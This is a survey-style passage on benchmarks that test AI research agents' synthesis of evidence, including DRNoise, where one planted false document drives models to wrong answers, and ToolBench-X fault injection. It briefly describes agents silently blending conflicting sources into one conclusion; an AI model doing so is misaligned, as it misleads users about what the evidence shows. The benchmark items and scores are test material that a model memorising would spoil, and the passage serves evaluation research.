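τ³-bench's banking tasks already include this test. By this split, Claude 4.5 Opus lost 15 points to search (using a terminal) and 60 points afterwards. In banking, "afterwards" also includes carrying out a long series of calls. A research question with no actions to take would give a purer measure of synthesis.

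*AuthTrace* (2026) is one such measure, and uses questions about collections of texts by a single author. With the right passages supplied, scores were 81.6 on questions that need one document and 69.8 on questions that need many. Search can't explain the difference, so it probably comes from the extra work of combining documents.

A model may already know some answers, so the test also needs a condition with no evidence. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) includes one, and points out that supplying evidence doesn't guarantee the best possible score. A model may do better with search on some questions, because retrieved passages can include helpful text around the key sentences.

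A model given only relevant evidence also doesn't have to decide what is relevant. *MetaSyn* (2026), a benchmark on reviews of scientific studies, therefore has two versions. One supplies only the reference articles, while the other puts them ahead of the ordinary search results, so the agent still has to choose. *DocScope* (2026) gives models the right pages of a long document, then the right regions of those pages, then the facts themselves. Models improved most when given the facts, which suggests that their main problem was extracting them from the page.

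Neither DEEPSYNTH nor iAgentBench runs this experiment, although both have most of what it requires. DEEPSYNTH's annotators had to save the data files they used, so researchers could give an agent the six polls and the election result. For iAgentBench, the original web pages would be a better input than the extracted claims. Language models have already confirmed that the claims lead to the answer, so other models would probably score very well with them.

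### When the sources disagree

Both benchmarks exclude conflicting evidence. Paul and colleagues dropped sources that contradicted verified ones, and told annotators to make sure that no conflicting official data could lead to a different valid answer. Dammu and colleagues reject questions without a single best answer. These rules are sensible for grading, but they leave out one of the hardest parts of research, handling sources that disagree. BFCL's search questions have much the same limitation.

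*DRNOISE* (2026) shows how much this can matter. Each of its 100 tasks has two sets of records that lead to the same answer, which no single record states. One task asks which supplier held a current safety certificate and also delivered all its March shipments on time. The agent has to combine certificates with delivery records to get the answer, Brindle Components. The second version of the task adds only one document, a short trade review that names a different supplier.

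| Model | Without the false document | With it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% |

These models could find and combine the records. When the false document contained a direct answer, they usually accepted it, often after a shorter search. In some runs they gave the false answer even after retrieving records that refuted it. All four models would have scored highly on a benchmark without conflicting documents, and this weakness would not have shown up.

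Grading could also reward an agent for noticing a conflict. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) has a judge decide whether the sources substantially disagree and, if so, whether the agent blended them into one conclusion without saying so. Under this rule, an agent that reports two figures and says they conflict does better than one that picks the right figure by luck and doesn't mention the conflict.

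DRNoise uses documents, and neither DEEPSYNTH nor iAgentBench tests whether an agent can fill in a function's typed arguments or safely change a system. A benchmark with typed functions that return conflicting results would test both calling functions and reconciling what they return. *VAKRA* (August 2026) offers more than 8,000 working APIs and requires agents to combine their results with documents in chains of two to five steps, but it seems to test chaining more than handling conflicting results.

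The closest match is ToolBench-X, which came out at the end of June. In *Beyond Function Calling*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) built 1,106 tasks with 4,956 working tools, then introduced one of five kinds of fault into each task, always leaving at least one route to the correct answer. In one kind, "cross-source conflict", the results from several tools may be inconsistent, incomplete or in different formats.

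| Model | All faults | Cross-source conflict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | 51.3% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.3% | 35.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.0% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 30.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 21.2% | 13.7% |

The conflict score measures more than reconciliation, since a missing result or an unusual format also counts as a conflict. A run passes if the final response contains the correct answer, so an agent might pass by listing both conflicting values. Surprisingly, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, did much better than Kimi K2.6. The way the benchmark ran the models may explain some of that gap.

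The nearest equivalent from the second half of the year is *CLASHarness* (October 2026), which tests computer-operating agents when tools, files, images and messages from other agents contradict each other. The paper describes existing benchmarks as assuming a consistent environment, which is true of DEEPSYNTH and iAgentBench but not of DRNoise or ToolBench-X.
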